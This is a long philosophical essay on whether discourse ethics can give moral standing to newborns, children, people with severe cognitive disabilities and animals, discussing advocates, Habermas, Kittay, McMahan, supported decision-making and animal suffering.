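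Some of those represented can eventually answer for themselves. The boy whose parents banned the television series can tell them at twenty whether they were right, and some adults with cognitive disabilities can answer now with support in making decisions. An advocate who expects such an answer has a reason to avoid irreversible decisions. But later approval isn't very good evidence that a decision was right. If a young man is glad that the court put him into care, care itself may have made him someone who approves of it. If he still objects, his objection is better evidence because it has survived the same influence.

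Designers of systems that speak for competent adults value hearing from the people represented. *Habermolt* (2026), which is about AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf while she is away, requires that she write her own input and be able to inspect and correct what the agent said in her name. An advocate for chickens, or for a newborn who dies in intensive care, has neither safeguard.

The most modest defence of advocates is that they raise interests that nobody else would mention. Without an advocate, the hospital committee might approve night tests without considering the newborns' sleep. Krebs's objection doesn't apply to this defence, since nobody has to pretend that the newborns have spoken. Any attentive committee member could make the same point without the title of advocate, but the other members have come to discuss budgets and staffing, and the newborns can't remind them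 about sleep.

### Dryzek's alternative: representing views

In a later proposal, Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that a person can represent a *discourse*, which doesn't require anyone to speak for chickens or newborns. They use the word differently from Habermas, to mean a shared way of seeing things, made up of concepts, assumptions and judgments, such as market liberalism or sustainable development. Their opening example is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice and hadn't asked him to do so. They think his claim makes most sense if he represents a discourse about Africa, in which Africans appear as victims of an unjust world who can do little for themselves and have a claim on the conscience of the rich.

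Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest a Chamber of Discourses, where every way of seeing relevant to a decision would have a spokesperson, no matter how many people hold it. They mainly argue that a policy improves when people criticise it from all sides, and one good critic per side may be enough for this. Including a view that nobody holds can even help, which is presumably why the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. They also cite an experiment in which the weight of a message depended more on how often people repeated it than on how many people put it forward.

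They add a moral argument. Most people see the world in more than one way. For example, a government employee may vote for a party because its rival would cut her job, even though she prefers the rival on moral grounds. Her vote expresses only her concern about her job, whereas a Chamber of Discourses would represent both concerns.

Dryzek and Niemeyer had human politics in mind, especially international bodies with no clear electorate, but their idea is easy to apply to animals. A committee on chicken farming could hear from someone who wants larger cages, someone who thinks nobody should own animals, and someone who defends the industry. None of them would claim to speak with the chickens' authority, so Krebs's charge of disguise would no longer apply.

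Dryzek and Niemeyer don't give discourses any moral standing beyond that of the individuals who subscribe to them. Chickens don't subscribe to any, so the moral argument for representing discourses gives them no claim to be mentioned. The argument about better decisions still applies, but whether a decision about cages is better depends partly on whether chickens count. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that Bono's critics could accept that he represents a discourse but deny that this does Africans any good. Similarly, a committee could hear every existing view about chickens and still not hear about the worst part of their lives, if nobody has noticed it yet.

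### Who appoints an advocate, and can she block a norm?

Like Bono, most organisations that speak for animals appointed themselves. The Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on environmental decision-making, gives such organisations standing to speak for nature. Von Essen and Allen (2017), in *Solidarity Between Human and Non-Human Animals*, ask what stops these organisations from inventing what they say, since animals can neither authorise nor disown them. Fortunate people who speak for victims of injustice can guard against paternalism by listening to the victims' own stories, but animals cannot tell stories.

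As a substitute, von Essen and Allen look to the audience. They borrow an example from Kimberly Smith, who has written on animals and the liberal state. A Black congressman may feel answerable to Black Americans who didn't vote for him, and they can say publicly whether they accept his claim to represent them. For animals, the audience has to be other humans. So von Essen and Allen propose that organisations which claim to understand animals should convene a "mini-public", a panel of randomly chosen citizens who get time and information to consider a question. The organisation would set out what it thinks we owe the animals and defend this against criticism. The panel would then reach a verdict, like a jury, for newspapers and broadcasters to report. Von Essen and Allen didn't try this out on an actual panel, and they concede that a panel might still misrepresent the animals.

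A panel would probably be good at catching an organisation that exaggerates. But a random panel on chicken farming would consist mostly of people who eat eggs, and they would have good reason to scrutinise claims that could make eggs more expensive. They would have much less reason to notice that an advocate had asked for too little. Courts try to keep people with a stake in the verdict off the jury, but it is hard to see how a human panel could exclude such people when the case is about animals.

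Other ways of appointing an advocate have different weaknesses. Parents know their newborn better than anyone, but they may want it to sleep through the night for their own sake. A public official, like those appointed to represent future generations, has fewer private interests but has probably never met the child. A hospital would do well to hear both and to let either reopen a decision.

If a newborn's advocate can't block a norm, the newborn counts for less than the woman in the next ward, whose reasoned objection stands until someone answers it. If the advocate can block it, she has both her own say and the newborn's. Advocates with an unconditional veto would also soon reach a deadlock. Suppose a drug for newborns needs testing on monkeys. The monkeys' advocate rejects any norm that permits the tests, and the newborns' advocate rejects any norm that forbids them. No norm would then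 be valid, and the hospital would continue whatever it was already doing. Adults reach such deadlocks too, but they can change their minds about what they need or give way, while an advocate has no clear right to give way for someone else.

It seems best to treat the advocate's refusal as an objection that the others have to answer, not as a vote. This fits Habermas's idea that people in a practical discourse approve norms for reasons. A committee could then adopt a rule of postponing its decision until somebody has answered the advocate in terms of the newborns' interests, not only the hospital's convenience. The committee might still decide against her, because somebody has to decide when the time for discussion runs out.

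An adult can usually say when someone represents him badly, but a newborn cannot. If a newborn's advocate is wrong about the facts, observation may show it. She can also fail by staying silent, or by dropping a good claim for a bad reason, such as her friendship with the head of the laboratory. Dropping a claim for such a reason fails the newborns even if the night tests turn out to do them good. Others would need to know why she gave way to detect this failure, so an advocate should have to put her reasons in writing, particularly when she accepts a norm that burdens the newborns.

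## Infants and children

A newborn can't yet give the acceptance that (D) requires, but unlike a monkey or a chicken, she will probably learn to talk and later be able to take part in a practical discourse. As an adult, she may have views about how the hospital treated her. According to the argument from potential ability, we can therefore test a norm about newborns today by asking whether they could accept it, for good reasons, once they are able to argue.

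Nurses vaccinate newborns under a rule the newborns cannot discuss, although the needle hurts. Somebody has to guess what a child will later think of the rule. Once she grows up, she can find out which diseases the vaccine prevented and agree that it was worth a moment's pain, or she can disagree and press for a change that helps later newborns. Krebs's complaint that an advocate for chickens does all the judging alone therefore has less force when applied to infants.

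The grown woman isn't a perfect judge of how much a newborn's pain matters, though, because she is just another advocate, with interests of her own. Suppose the hospital stops giving newborns pain relief for minor operations because it is expensive and they won't remember the pain. She may not mind having gone without it, since she remembers nothing and has benefited from a better-funded hospital, but the operation still hurt at the time.

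### Potential speakers and infants who die

A newborn's future as a speaker doesn't give her a speaker's standing today, because someone who will have a status later doesn't yet have the rights that go with it. A medical student will probably become a doctor, but she can't prescribe drugs until she qualifies. A defender of the appeal to the newborn's future can reply that it needs only a future speaker who will live with the effects of what we do now, just as a builder who cuts corners can harm a tenant who moves in ten years later. This is true, but it protects only the adult the newborn will become. Those caring for her would have to handle her gently only because rough handling might affect that adult.

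The view that infants have standing only because they will later become speakers is weakest for infants who die before they can speak, because it gives them no standing. It implies that staff who neglected a newborn would wrong her if she survived with injuries but not if she died.

A defender can point out that (U) tests general norms, and that nobody knows at birth which infants will live. Those who survive can later reject a norm that permits neglect, and their rejection protects the others too. This argument covers most cases, but it would not cover a hospital norm that denies pain relief only to infants who are certain to die within days, because none of them will ever be able to reject it.

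If we ask what an infant who dies before she can speak would have said had she lived, it is hard to explain why we can't ask the same about a monkey, since both questions concern circumstances that will never arise. One difference is that the infant might have needed only a cure, while the monkey would need a different brain. Even that difference is doubtful if the infant's fatal defect is in her brain.

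### Habermas on human life before and after birth

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) gives newborns a standing that depends much less on what they may become. He wrote the main essay in 2001, when Germans were arguing about genetic tests on embryos and research that destroys them. One side saw the early embryo as a set of cells, and the other saw it as a potential person with basic rights. Habermas thinks both sides missed that something may not be ours to dispose of even if it isn't a person with rights.

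Habermas distinguishes human dignity from the dignity of human life. In his account, human dignity is an inviolability that exists only in relations of mutual respect between persons, not a property that someone has by nature, like blue eyes. Nobody may weigh it against other goods. A child comes under its protection at birth, when she enters a world of people who can talk to her and who see her as "one of us".

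Habermas says that human life before birth also has dignity, and that we have obligations towards a fetus for its own sake. That amounts to a weaker moral standing, since the law may in principle weigh an embryo's protection against other people's rights. He illustrates the difference with a change to the burial law in the German state of Bremen. Officials had classed fetuses as "ethical garbage", and the new law gave them anonymous collective graves in a cemetery. But according to a newspaper that Habermas quotes, the legislators thought it unreasonable to require the same burial as for people who had been born.

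This view answers the objection about infants who die young, because an infant who lives for an hour is already one of us. It also avoids giving full standing to every fertilised egg, which the argument from potential might require. But if standing comes from other people's recognition, an infant whom everyone ignores would lack it. In a note, Habermas says that from birth the capacity to be a person can be realised in one form or another, and he quotes the German philosopher Martin Seel, who gives all human beings the same right to a life as persons, however far they can lead one. This protects the ignored infant because she is human, but Skirbekk disputes that ground in the species-overlap argument.

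### Presumed consent and a fatal disease

Parents and doctors often can't wait until a child is able to agree. Habermas holds that they may presume the child's consent only to prevent extreme evils that practically everyone would reject, whatever sort of life they wanted.

Suppose a doctor can correct a gene in an embryo that would otherwise cause the child to die painfully before she is five. Habermas would have the doctor treat the embryo as the person it will become and ask what that person could say about the treatment. The doctor doesn't need to know what kind of life she will choose, because she would not have wanted the disease in any of them, and at eighteen she can confirm that he was right.

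If the treatment fails, nobody will ever confirm the child's presumed consent to it. Habermas notices a similar problem when parents have their embryos tested and discard those with a severe hereditary disease. A discarded embryo never becomes a person who could say she would have refused such a life. He finds it disconcerting for people to decide that someone else's life isn't worth living, and he says he isn't sure whether parents who do this are acting for the child.

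In another note he quotes the bioethicist John Harris, who wants an account of disability that covers newborns and "does not wait on subsequent ratification by the person concerned". This seems right for dying infants. Their doctors should relieve their pain because it is bad for them, and talk of presumed consent adds only a useful reminder to act for the infants' sake. But Krebs says discourse ethics was built to avoid judgments about what is bad for someone.

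Presumed consent is more useful as a limit on what adults may do. A surgeon can presume a newborn's consent to an operation on a heart defect that would otherwise kill her within weeks. The surgeon can't presume another newborn's consent to removing a harmless extra finger, because that child may grow up content to have it. On Habermas's standard, the surgeon should wait and ask her when she is older.

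### Choosing a child's talent

Suppose parents could choose genes for mathematical talent, and their daughter turns out to love music. Habermas fears that she would see her parents as co-authors of her life, and would no longer feel solely responsible for it. He accepts that she could leave the talent unused, and he doesn't object to parents having ambitions for their children. But she can't argue with a gene, whereas parents who push a child towards mathematics in the ordinary way have to talk to her, and she can answer back. When she grows up, she can examine their reasons and break away from them.

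Habermas also thinks that choosing a child's talents before birth would damage the equality between generations. Parents normally lose their power over a child as she grows up. She can never become her parents' parent, but by begetting her they decide only that she exists, not what she will be like. If they also choose her talents, they have a say in her character that she can never have in theirs. Habermas believes that people can regard one another as moral equals only if no one's dependence on another is irreversible in this way. This matters for practical discourse because a participant's yes or no counts only if it is her own.

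Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy were unconvinced, seeing no reason why it should matter whether nature or a designer settled a person's genes. Dieter Birnbacher pointed out that nobody has found it hard to treat test-tube babies as equals as they have grown up. Habermas answers that the harm lies in how a genetically designed daughter sees herself, which fair treatment by others won't cure. But then his case depends on how such daughters would actually feel, and he himself asks why people shouldn't get used to being designed. *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship* (McConnell 2010) traces similar worries back to C. S. Lewis and the theologian Paul Ramsey, and argues that they fail even though they resonate with many people.

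The comparison with upbringing is harder to answer. Some parents drill a child in tennis from an age when she can't refuse, and the effects may be as permanent as those of genetic enhancement. Habermas accepts this and concludes that such training deserves the same criticism. His position is consistent, but it extends the criticism to much else that parents do. Parents also choose a child's first language, which she can't later change, and hardly anyone resents them as co-authors of her life for that reason. So permanence can't be the whole problem. The objection is strongest when parents fix something narrow for a purpose of their own, and weaker when they choose something useful in almost any life, such as a good memory. Habermas replies that a good memory can be a curse for someone who would like to forget. That is true, but parents can't foresee all the consequences of teaching a child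 to read either.

In one of his replies to the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Habermas says that the moral objection to a genetic intervention remains the same even if the person it harms is unable to raise it. If an injury to someone's sense of autonomy can be objectionable without her own complaint, it is hard to see why a newborn's pain could not be.

### Children who can argue a little

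A seven-year-old can make claims and back them up, though not always well. According to Stojanov, a follower of Kant would respect her for the rational adult she may become. He objects that this "prospective respect", a term he takes from fellow philosopher of education Randall Curren, does not respect the child as she is now. The argument from potential ability has the same fault.

Stojanov's own argument starts from a parallel that Habermas draws between truth and moral rightness. Even a belief that everyone has good reason to accept may be false, because the world doesn't depend on our agreement. No independent world makes moral norms right or wrong, yet people can agree on a norm after a fair discussion and still be wrong. They find this out when they meet people whose interests and views they hadn't considered. So to justify norms, they must keep including people unlike themselves. Children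 see things very differently from adults, and leaving them out deprives adults of a source of correction. Stojanov infers that discourse ethics requires including children *as children*, although he knows of no place where Habermas says so.

Stojanov thinks discourse ethics needs some correction. The theory treats participants as equals who deal with one another reciprocally, but a child can't match an adult in abstract thinking, so equality can't mean equal ability by adult standards. Respect must also include what he calls epistemic respect, which means taking a child's views seriously as something that might improve adults' moral knowledge, and being ready to revise adult norms because of them.

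Christopher Martin, whose position Stojanov discusses, also wants to include children, but thinks adults should treat their claims with "circumspection" according to how well the children can deliberate. He sees their inclusion partly as training. Stojanov objects that once children have learned to argue as adults do, they can no longer offer adults a different view. He is more sympathetic to Johannes Giesinger, who gives the child's present individuality priority over her future autonomy when the two conflict, and who argues that children need others to recognise their claims to develop self-respect. But Giesinger doesn't say whether adults can learn anything about morality from children.

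As evidence of what children can do, Stojanov describes his son's class at a primary school in a large German city. Many of the children's parents are immigrants, and his son arrived speaking almost no German. The children became friends or adversaries because of one another's characters and took no notice of origins. He says that adults sort people by ethnic group, and that even well-meant support for a group can put new limits on its members.

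This doesn't quite show what Stojanov needs, because none of the children argued that origins shouldn't matter. He watched them and drew that conclusion himself, much as an advocate for chickens would. The children may also be too young to have met the discrimination that such support tries to make up for. A better case would be a seven-year-old who asks why the hospital bars visitors under twelve when the patient is her mother. She has objected to a norm and given a reason, and the staff have to answer her or change the rule.

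### Being heard and being protected

Suppose a hospital operates on the same child several times as she grows up. At birth she can only cry, and someone else has to speak for her. At four she can say that the mask frightens her and that she wants her father there. At nine she can ask whether the operation could wait until after the holidays, and at fifteen she can question the surgeon's estimate of the risks. Her say can reasonably grow with her ability to give reasons. Martin's circumspection makes sense when a nine-year-old makes a claim about her health in thirty years' time, but much less when a four-year-old says she is afraid of the mask, since nobody knows more about that fear than she does.

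A newborn's inability to argue shouldn't affect how much anaesthetic she gets, which should depend on her size and health. A surgeon who relieved her pain less thoroughly for that reason would be confusing how far to rely on what a patient says with how much the patient's pain matters. A fifteen-year-old can suffer in ways that a newborn can't, for instance by missing an exam, so she may need protection from more things. But the same pain should count equally at either age.

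Habermas remarks that people feel their bodily frailty most in childhood, illness and old age. This is a reason not to make protection increase with the ability to argue, because people would then have the least protection when they needed it most.

Protecting a child can conflict with listening to her. A girl who had heart surgery as a newborn might, at fifteen, refuse another operation she needs to survive. Her surgeons could presume her consent when she was a newborn, since almost nobody wants to die of a heart defect, but they can't presume it once she has said no. They might still be right to operate if she has misunderstood her chances and there is no time to explain, but then they are protecting her against her will and shouldn't claim that she agreed. They also owe her their reasons, which she may still reject when she is thirty.

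## People with severe cognitive disability

The argument from potential ability is already hard to apply to infants who die young, and it does not apply at all to a man of forty who has never used language and never will. A girl who has heart surgery as a newborn can tell her surgeons fifteen years later what she thinks of her treatment, but this man will never be able to accept or reject the way a hospital treated him. If we owe him anything under discourse ethics, we must owe it to him as he is now.

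### Who can argue and who can't

Most disabled people can argue, so they don't raise this problem. Communicative competence doesn't require speech, hearing or quick thinking. A deaf woman can object to a hospital rule in sign language, and a man whose cerebral palsy affects his speech can type his objection. Most people with an intellectual disability have a mild one, and can explain why a rule is unfair.

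Other conditions impair reasoning only some of the time. Schramme (2021), in *Capable deliberators*, argues that we should presume that people with what he calls "minority minds" are capable of taking part in discussion. Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić (2024) report in *Disabilities, Epistemic Injustice, and Deliberative Democracy* that one of his examples is schizophrenia, which may cause delusions only during psychotic episodes. A patient who can't follow an argument during an episode may be able to argue well after it ends.

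Some people with severe cognitive disability can state preferences with help. A woman may not understand a consent form, but she can point to a photograph of the ward she prefers, or tell a sister she trusts that the needle frightens her, and her fear is a reason for refusing it. She may not be able to judge a rule for all patients by everyone's interests, as (U) requires. Unlike a four-year-old, though, she may have years of experience of hospitals.

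That leaves people who use no language. The philosopher Alexandra Smith has a brother, Travis, who doesn't speak and makes little eye contact. In *Learning from Profound Intellectual Disability*, Smith (2021) argues that such people differ from others in that they and other people can't communicate with each other through language, and that we shouldn't think of them only as extremely lacking in intelligence. They communicate in other ways, and Smith is interested in expressions that depend on a particular relationship and also deepen it. For instance, a man's sister might find great meaning in a tug at the sleeve that his nurse wouldn't understand.

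Smith contrasts her experience with that of the journalist Karl Taro Greenfeld, who wrote a memoir about his brother Noah. Late in the book, Noah learns to talk a little and tells Greenfeld in family therapy that he needs him. In the next chapter, Greenfeld admits that he imagined the scene and that Noah never spoke. Greenfeld suspects that his brother is unknowable. Smith doesn't think Travis is unknowable, or at least not in a different way from anyone else.

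Philosophers who debate moral standing often have a different group in mind, people whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls radically cognitively disabled. The entry stipulates that they lack, or have only very limited forms of, abilities such as being aware of oneself over time or acting on reasons. Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability, sees no reason to assume that anyone fits this description. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher who doubts that all humans have equal standing, replies that some people very probably do, because the brain develops gradually and its development must sometimes stop before these abilities appear. He is probably right, but his argument doesn't show who these people are. Even after observing for many years that a man uses no language, we can only infer that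 he has no awareness of himself.

### Gestures as arguments

The Spanish philosopher Manuel Aparicio Payá thinks discourse ethics can include all people with severe cognitive disabilities on its own terms. His *Ética discursiva y diversidad funcional* (2018; "Discourse Ethics and Functional Diversity", where "functional diversity" is a Spanish alternative to the word "disability") builds on two footnotes by Benhabib. Benhabib suggests that no sharp line separates argument from gestures and other communication without language, so people with extreme cognitive disabilities already belong to the community of discourse. She says all of them are moral and legal persons, though not all are moral and legal agents.

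Aparicio Payá finds support for this in Apel, for whom virtual arguments include meaningful actions and human bodily expressions as well as sentences, so far as somebody can put them into words. When an autistic boy becomes agitated because a nurse has changed his routine, he is making a claim, and the nurse has to imagine how he would explain it. If he can't explain it himself, somebody must represent him, and the nurse has to justify her interpretation to others.

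Apel discussed the case of an old uncle, ill and senile, who can no longer speak. He says the nephew should ask whether, if a real discussion could take place, everyone affected, including the uncle, could accept the consequences of what he proposes to do. The nephew should also take expert advice about what the uncle needs. Apel adds that it would be good if the nephew acted out of love or compassion, but that the rule also covers cases where he feels neither. The uncle's case differs from that of a person who has never spoken, because the nephew can remember what his uncle used to say.

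Apel's definition also mentions only human expressions, and this limit is as hard to justify here as it was in his basic norm. A dog's whine at a closed door is at least as easy to put into words as the autistic boy's expressions, and much easier than those of some people with profound disabilities. Aparicio Payá could answer that the human way of life is bound up with language, so we understand even a speechless human body through language. But people also understand their dogs through language, and talk to them at length.

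One could instead appeal openly to the species, as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon does. His moral theory resembles discourse ethics in judging principles by whether people could reasonably reject them, and he suggests two reasons for including humans who can't make this judgment. They belong to a kind whose members normally can, which was also Carl Cohen's reason, and they are born of human parents, which gives other humans a reason to treat them as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these reasons don't apply to the same beings. Intelligent Martians would have to respect a man who uses no language if his standing comes from the norm of his species, but they could ignore him if it comes from the tie of birth, which they don't share.

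Neither reason depends on an ability, so nobody can refute them by finding an animal that has it and a human who doesn't. But neither rests on anything about the man himself that others should respond to. McMahan thinks that only a kind of moral alchemy could turn facts about the nature of some individuals into duties towards others who lack that nature. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell try to bring the explanation back to the individual by saying that a disabled man could have had the usual abilities if he had been luckier, while a chimpanzee could not. David DeGrazia asks why bad luck should give anyone moral standing. Bad luck is a good reason to help the man, but that reason assumes he already has moral standing.

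### Kittay, McMahan and the convictions behind them

McMahan holds that intrinsic moral standing belongs to persons, meaning beings who are conscious of themselves as subjects and whose mental states are linked over time. These links give a person a stake in her own future, which he calls a time-relative interest. On this view, a human being without them can still suffer, and it is wrong to hurt him needlessly, as it is to hurt a rat. But killing him isn't wrong in the way killing a person is. McMahan accepts that we should then treat humans and animals with similar abilities more alike. He thinks that most of the change should be in how we treat animals, but that not all of it can be. If it were seriously wrong to kill an infant born without most of its brain, he argues, it would also be seriously wrong to kill an animal that can't be conscious at all.

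Kittay gives full standing to every child of human parents. Everyone, she says, is "some mother's child". She thinks a person's worth comes from her place in relationships where people care for those who depend on them, and where affection and trust grow between them. Parents mourn when their child is born without most of its brain, but not when a supposed pregnancy turns out to be a tumour, even though the tumour is biologically human. Kittay says her daughter Sesha taught her that being human isn't essentially a matter of thought and reason.

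The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry thinks that neither theory supports its author's conclusions. His *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) begins with pets. People care for pets, treat them as family and mourn them, so if relationships give standing, pets should have it. Kittay denies this because she regards humanity as one family to which animals don't belong. But families are often unkind, and Kittay herself allows "adequate substitutes" for them, so what counts as a family is partly negotiable. Häyry concludes that Kittay has already decided to include all humans and exclude all animals, and that this decision determines which relationships she counts.

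Häyry argues that McMahan has a similar difficulty with newborns, whose interest in living is hardly stronger than that of a fetus late in pregnancy. McMahan still wants to say that killing the newborn is generally worse. He considers the bond between a baby and its parents, but some parents don't bond with their baby. He relies more on the point that others can take over the care of a newborn, whereas only the pregnant woman can carry the fetus. Häyry thinks McMahan has switched from his own theory to the conviction that newborns *must* be treated differently.

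Häyry calls this common ground "discoursive humanity". He means that the limits of humanity are open to discussion, and that each side argues from a boundary it can't give up. He wants philosophers to negotiate these boundaries instead of presenting them as facts. In the meantime, he suggests following Kittay on disabled people and McMahan on animals, since each view extends protection to that group.

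His case against Kittay is stronger than his case against McMahan. Someone who thinks that a newborn and a fetus have equally weak interests can still think it worse to kill the one that others can more easily keep alive. That judgment depends on how hard it is to keep each of them alive, and it needs no prior view about who belongs. Häyry's negotiations also have the same flaw as the hospital committee that decided whether monkeys count, because only people who can negotiate would take part.

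Following both philosophers may be consistent, even though it means saying that a chimpanzee has standing because of its abilities and that a disabled man has it despite lacking them. There may be more than one way to qualify. If either abilities or relationships are enough, Travis and Sesha both have standing, and the species-overlap argument doesn't threaten it. That argument counts only against the view that whatever includes all humans must also exclude all animals. Kittay does insist on this view, but Sesha would lose nothing if a dog had standing too.

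Smith's account still leaves some people out. She bases human equality on the ability to use the kind of expression that she and Travis share, so an infant who can't respond to anyone wouldn't qualify. If she required actual relationships, she would also exclude a man whom nobody has ever tried to get to know. But she requires an ability, which he may have even though everyone has neglected him.

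### Vulnerability and Cortina's compassion

A neglected man is certainly vulnerable, and Habermas regards morality as protection for the vulnerable. He distinguishes the frailty of the body from the frailty of a person's identity, which forms only through relations with other people and can be damaged by them. Aparicio Payá stresses that Habermas, in his later work, treats autonomy as a precarious thing that bodies and other people can support or undermine. Autonomy therefore needs protection while it is developing, when it weakens, and even when it is gone.

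If being vulnerable to bodily injury is enough for moral protection, then a man who uses no language is protected, but so is a laboratory monkey. If protection requires an identity gained through language, the monkey is excluded, and perhaps the man is too. Habermas avoids the dilemma, as he does with infants, by protecting everyone who is human, which makes species membership the criterion again. There might be a middle position, since the man can have an identity that depends on others without having words for it. If a hospital moves him away from the sister who understands him, he loses much of what makes his life his own. But some animals also form attachments, so this position might extend to them as well.

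Adela Cortina, a Spanish philosopher, puts compassion at the centre of her version of discourse ethics, the "ethics of cordial reason". She holds that people recognise one another as possible partners in discussion, as Apel said, but that they first recognise one another as "flesh of my flesh", a phrase from Genesis. This earlier bond doesn't depend on the two people being equally able, and Cortina thinks that without it nobody would care enough to discuss justice seriously. Aparicio Payá concludes that our duties to people without language come mainly from this bond, and only secondarily from the likeness between gestures and arguments.

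Cortina's appeal to compassion explains well why people bother to argue about justice, and what is missing from a committee that follows all of Alexy's rules but doesn't care about the patients. It is a less secure basis for standing, because people feel compassion so unevenly. People have often treated disabled people with disgust or indifference, even though their bodies are much alike. If duties depend on compassion, we owe least to those who arouse least of it. If instead we ought to feel compassion for everyone, something about each person must already make it appropriate. Cortina says both that we can discover each person's absolute value and that dignity has to be recognised by others, and it isn't clear how these fit together. But she wants schools and institutions to cultivate compassion, which makes most sense if people can be wrong not to feel it.

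### Objects of argument

Critics object that discourse theory discusses disabled people, or uses them to make an argument, but never treats them as people with arguments of their own. The history of the subject supports this objection, since disabled people served as test cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who wrote about the standing of cognitively disabled humans mainly wanted to challenge how animals or fetuses are treated, or the reasons given for that treatment. Aparicio Payá admits that discourse ethics has never dealt with disabled people systematically, and Benhabib's remarks on them are in footnotes.

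The political theorist Stacy Clifford wants people without speech to be physically present when others discuss matters that affect them. She describes a man called Charles, who has profound intellectual disabilities, and argues that his presence conveys needs that his mother and her supporters could not fully express without him. Schramme goes further and treats deliberation as a joint effort, in which a group reasons well because its members have different kinds of minds. He thinks we can't list the abilities each member needs, and that calling some people mere contributors continues the injustice.

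Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić disagree. They distinguish deliberators, who can weigh what others say and change their own views in response, from informants, who can't do this but can supply information deliberators need. An informant may be the most important person present. Suppose visitors to a ward have to leave at eight, and a patient who uses no language panics every evening when his sister goes, because nobody else understands his signals. If the staff review the rule with him present, they may learn more about its effects than they would from his sister's letter of complaint.

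The distinction fits discourse ethics better than Schramme's model, since (D) concerns people who accept norms for reasons. But the patient can't object if the staff misread his panic as a symptom and sedate him, so an informant still needs an advocate. *Disabled lives in deliberative systems* (2020) suggests looking beyond the single meeting to all the places where citizens discuss things. Disabled people could also contribute through their own groups and through representatives of their outlook, much as Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed.

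### Supported and substituted decisions

On a related legal question, Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to make decisions that have legal force, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. The article also requires states to give disabled people access to the support they may need to use this power.

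Under substituted decision-making, a court or doctor finds that a woman can't decide for herself, and a guardian decides for her, usually based on what he thinks is best for her. Under supported decision-making, she decides and others help. Someone might explain an operation with pictures, give her a day to think about it, and bring in the sister who can follow her speech. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention told states to replace substituted decision-making altogether. It rejected tests of mental capacity as grounds for removing legal capacity, partly because they rest on the assumption that assessors can know the inner workings of someone's mind. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after serious efforts, the committee wants others to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests.

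Many psychiatrists and governments think this goes too far, and Canada reserved the right to keep substituted decision-making, with safeguards, when it ratified the Convention. For a man who uses no language, the best interpretation of his will must largely be somebody else's decision. It still matters whether that person asks about his will or his best interests. Suppose he fights off the dentist's mask but lets his sister clean his teeth. Someone who asks about his best interests will probably start with the state of his teeth and look for a way to get the mask on, while someone who asks about his will starts with the fact that he accepts his sister's help but not the dentist's, and may invite her to hold the mask.

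Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a good supporter to an artificial limb. She does part of a person's thinking by drawing out his preferences and working out what follows from them, without substituting her own ideas. David Wasserman and McMahan reply that if she does all the thinking, it is hard to see how the result can be his.

In Greenfeld's imagined scenes, Noah starts to talk after his carers try facilitated communication, a once-popular method in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand as he points to letters. When psychologists showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers named what the helper had seen. Most of the helpers didn't know that they were writing the messages themselves. So a supporter needs checks from people who don't share her hopes, such as a second helper who hasn't heard the first one's interpretation.

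### Who may judge someone incompetent

Article 12 concerns a person's own affairs, whereas (D) concerns norms for everyone. A woman might, with help, decide well about her own operation and still be unable to assess a rule about waiting lists. But her right to decide about the operation doesn't depend on passing a test of her ability to argue. Discourse ethics could likewise require the other participants to ask whether they have explained the matter in a way she can follow before they ask whether she is competent.

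Alexy's rules don't specify who decides whether someone is competent to take part. If the other participants decide, they have a motive to exclude her, because agreement is easier without her objections. She can hardly appeal, since they may treat her protest as a further sign of incompetence. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it epistemic injustice when people wrong someone as a knower, for example by believing her less because of prejudice. Schramme thinks the general exclusion of people with mental disabilities from discussion is an injustice of this kind.

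Wrongly judging someone incapable of communication can also make him so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people usually respond to another human being with speech, touch and facial expressions that invite an answer, and that this treatment can bring about communication and mental development. A child whom everyone thinks incapable gets less of it. People who spend a long time with someone who at first seemed unresponsive often report coming to recognise his moods and wishes. Failing to talk to a man who understands a good deal may ruin his life, which is much worse than talking for years to a man who understands nothing.

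The encyclopedia proposes on these grounds that we presume every human being to have full moral standing, perhaps without letting any evidence rebut the presumption. It admits that this may seem grudging, because if we had perfectly accurate tests, we could drop the presumption for some people and would have to call that progress. The presumption therefore works better for deciding whom to listen to than for deciding whose suffering matters, since an adult's pain, like a newborn's, counts whatever a test shows.

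Presuming that someone is competent can also do harm. A woman who refuses an operation may not understand that she will die without it. If doctors may ever override her, they should have to show that she can't make this particular decision now, even after they have tried to help her understand it. Someone with no stake in the outcome should judge whether they have shown this. If she challenges that judgment, she should have the support of someone she trusts. The judgment shouldn't be used to discount her views on other matters, such as the hospital's visiting hours.

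## Animals

A hospital might keep a dog that visits patients, buy eggs from a farm that cages its hens, and serve wild fish on Fridays. The staff know the dog, but few have seen the hens and none have seen the fish alive. None of these animals will ever join a practical discourse, and none has human parents, so the arguments used for newborns and disabled adults do not apply to them.

Habermas discussed animals most fully in section 13 of "Remarks on Discourse Ethics", a long 1991 essay published in English in *Justification and Application* (1993). He was replying to Günther Patzig, a German philosopher who wanted a Kantian ecological ethics and thought that discourse ethics was too centred on humans.

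### Patzig's argument about pain

Kant held that people shouldn't be cruel to animals because cruelty corrupts their own character. By this reasoning, a castaway who torments a dog on an empty island wrongs only himself. Some of Kant's modern followers hold a similar view. Krebs reports that the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat explains the feeling that we owe something to animals as compassion that extends beyond what morality can demand.

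Habermas says we have an unmistakable sense that avoiding cruelty to "all creatures capable of suffering" is a moral duty, and not merely prudent or part of a good life. He adds that animals are vulnerable creatures "whose physical integrity we must protect for its own sake". In *Interspecies Cosmopolitanism* (2011), Eduardo Mendieta points out that this breaks with Kant, who recognised duties concerning animals only as indirect duties to humans.

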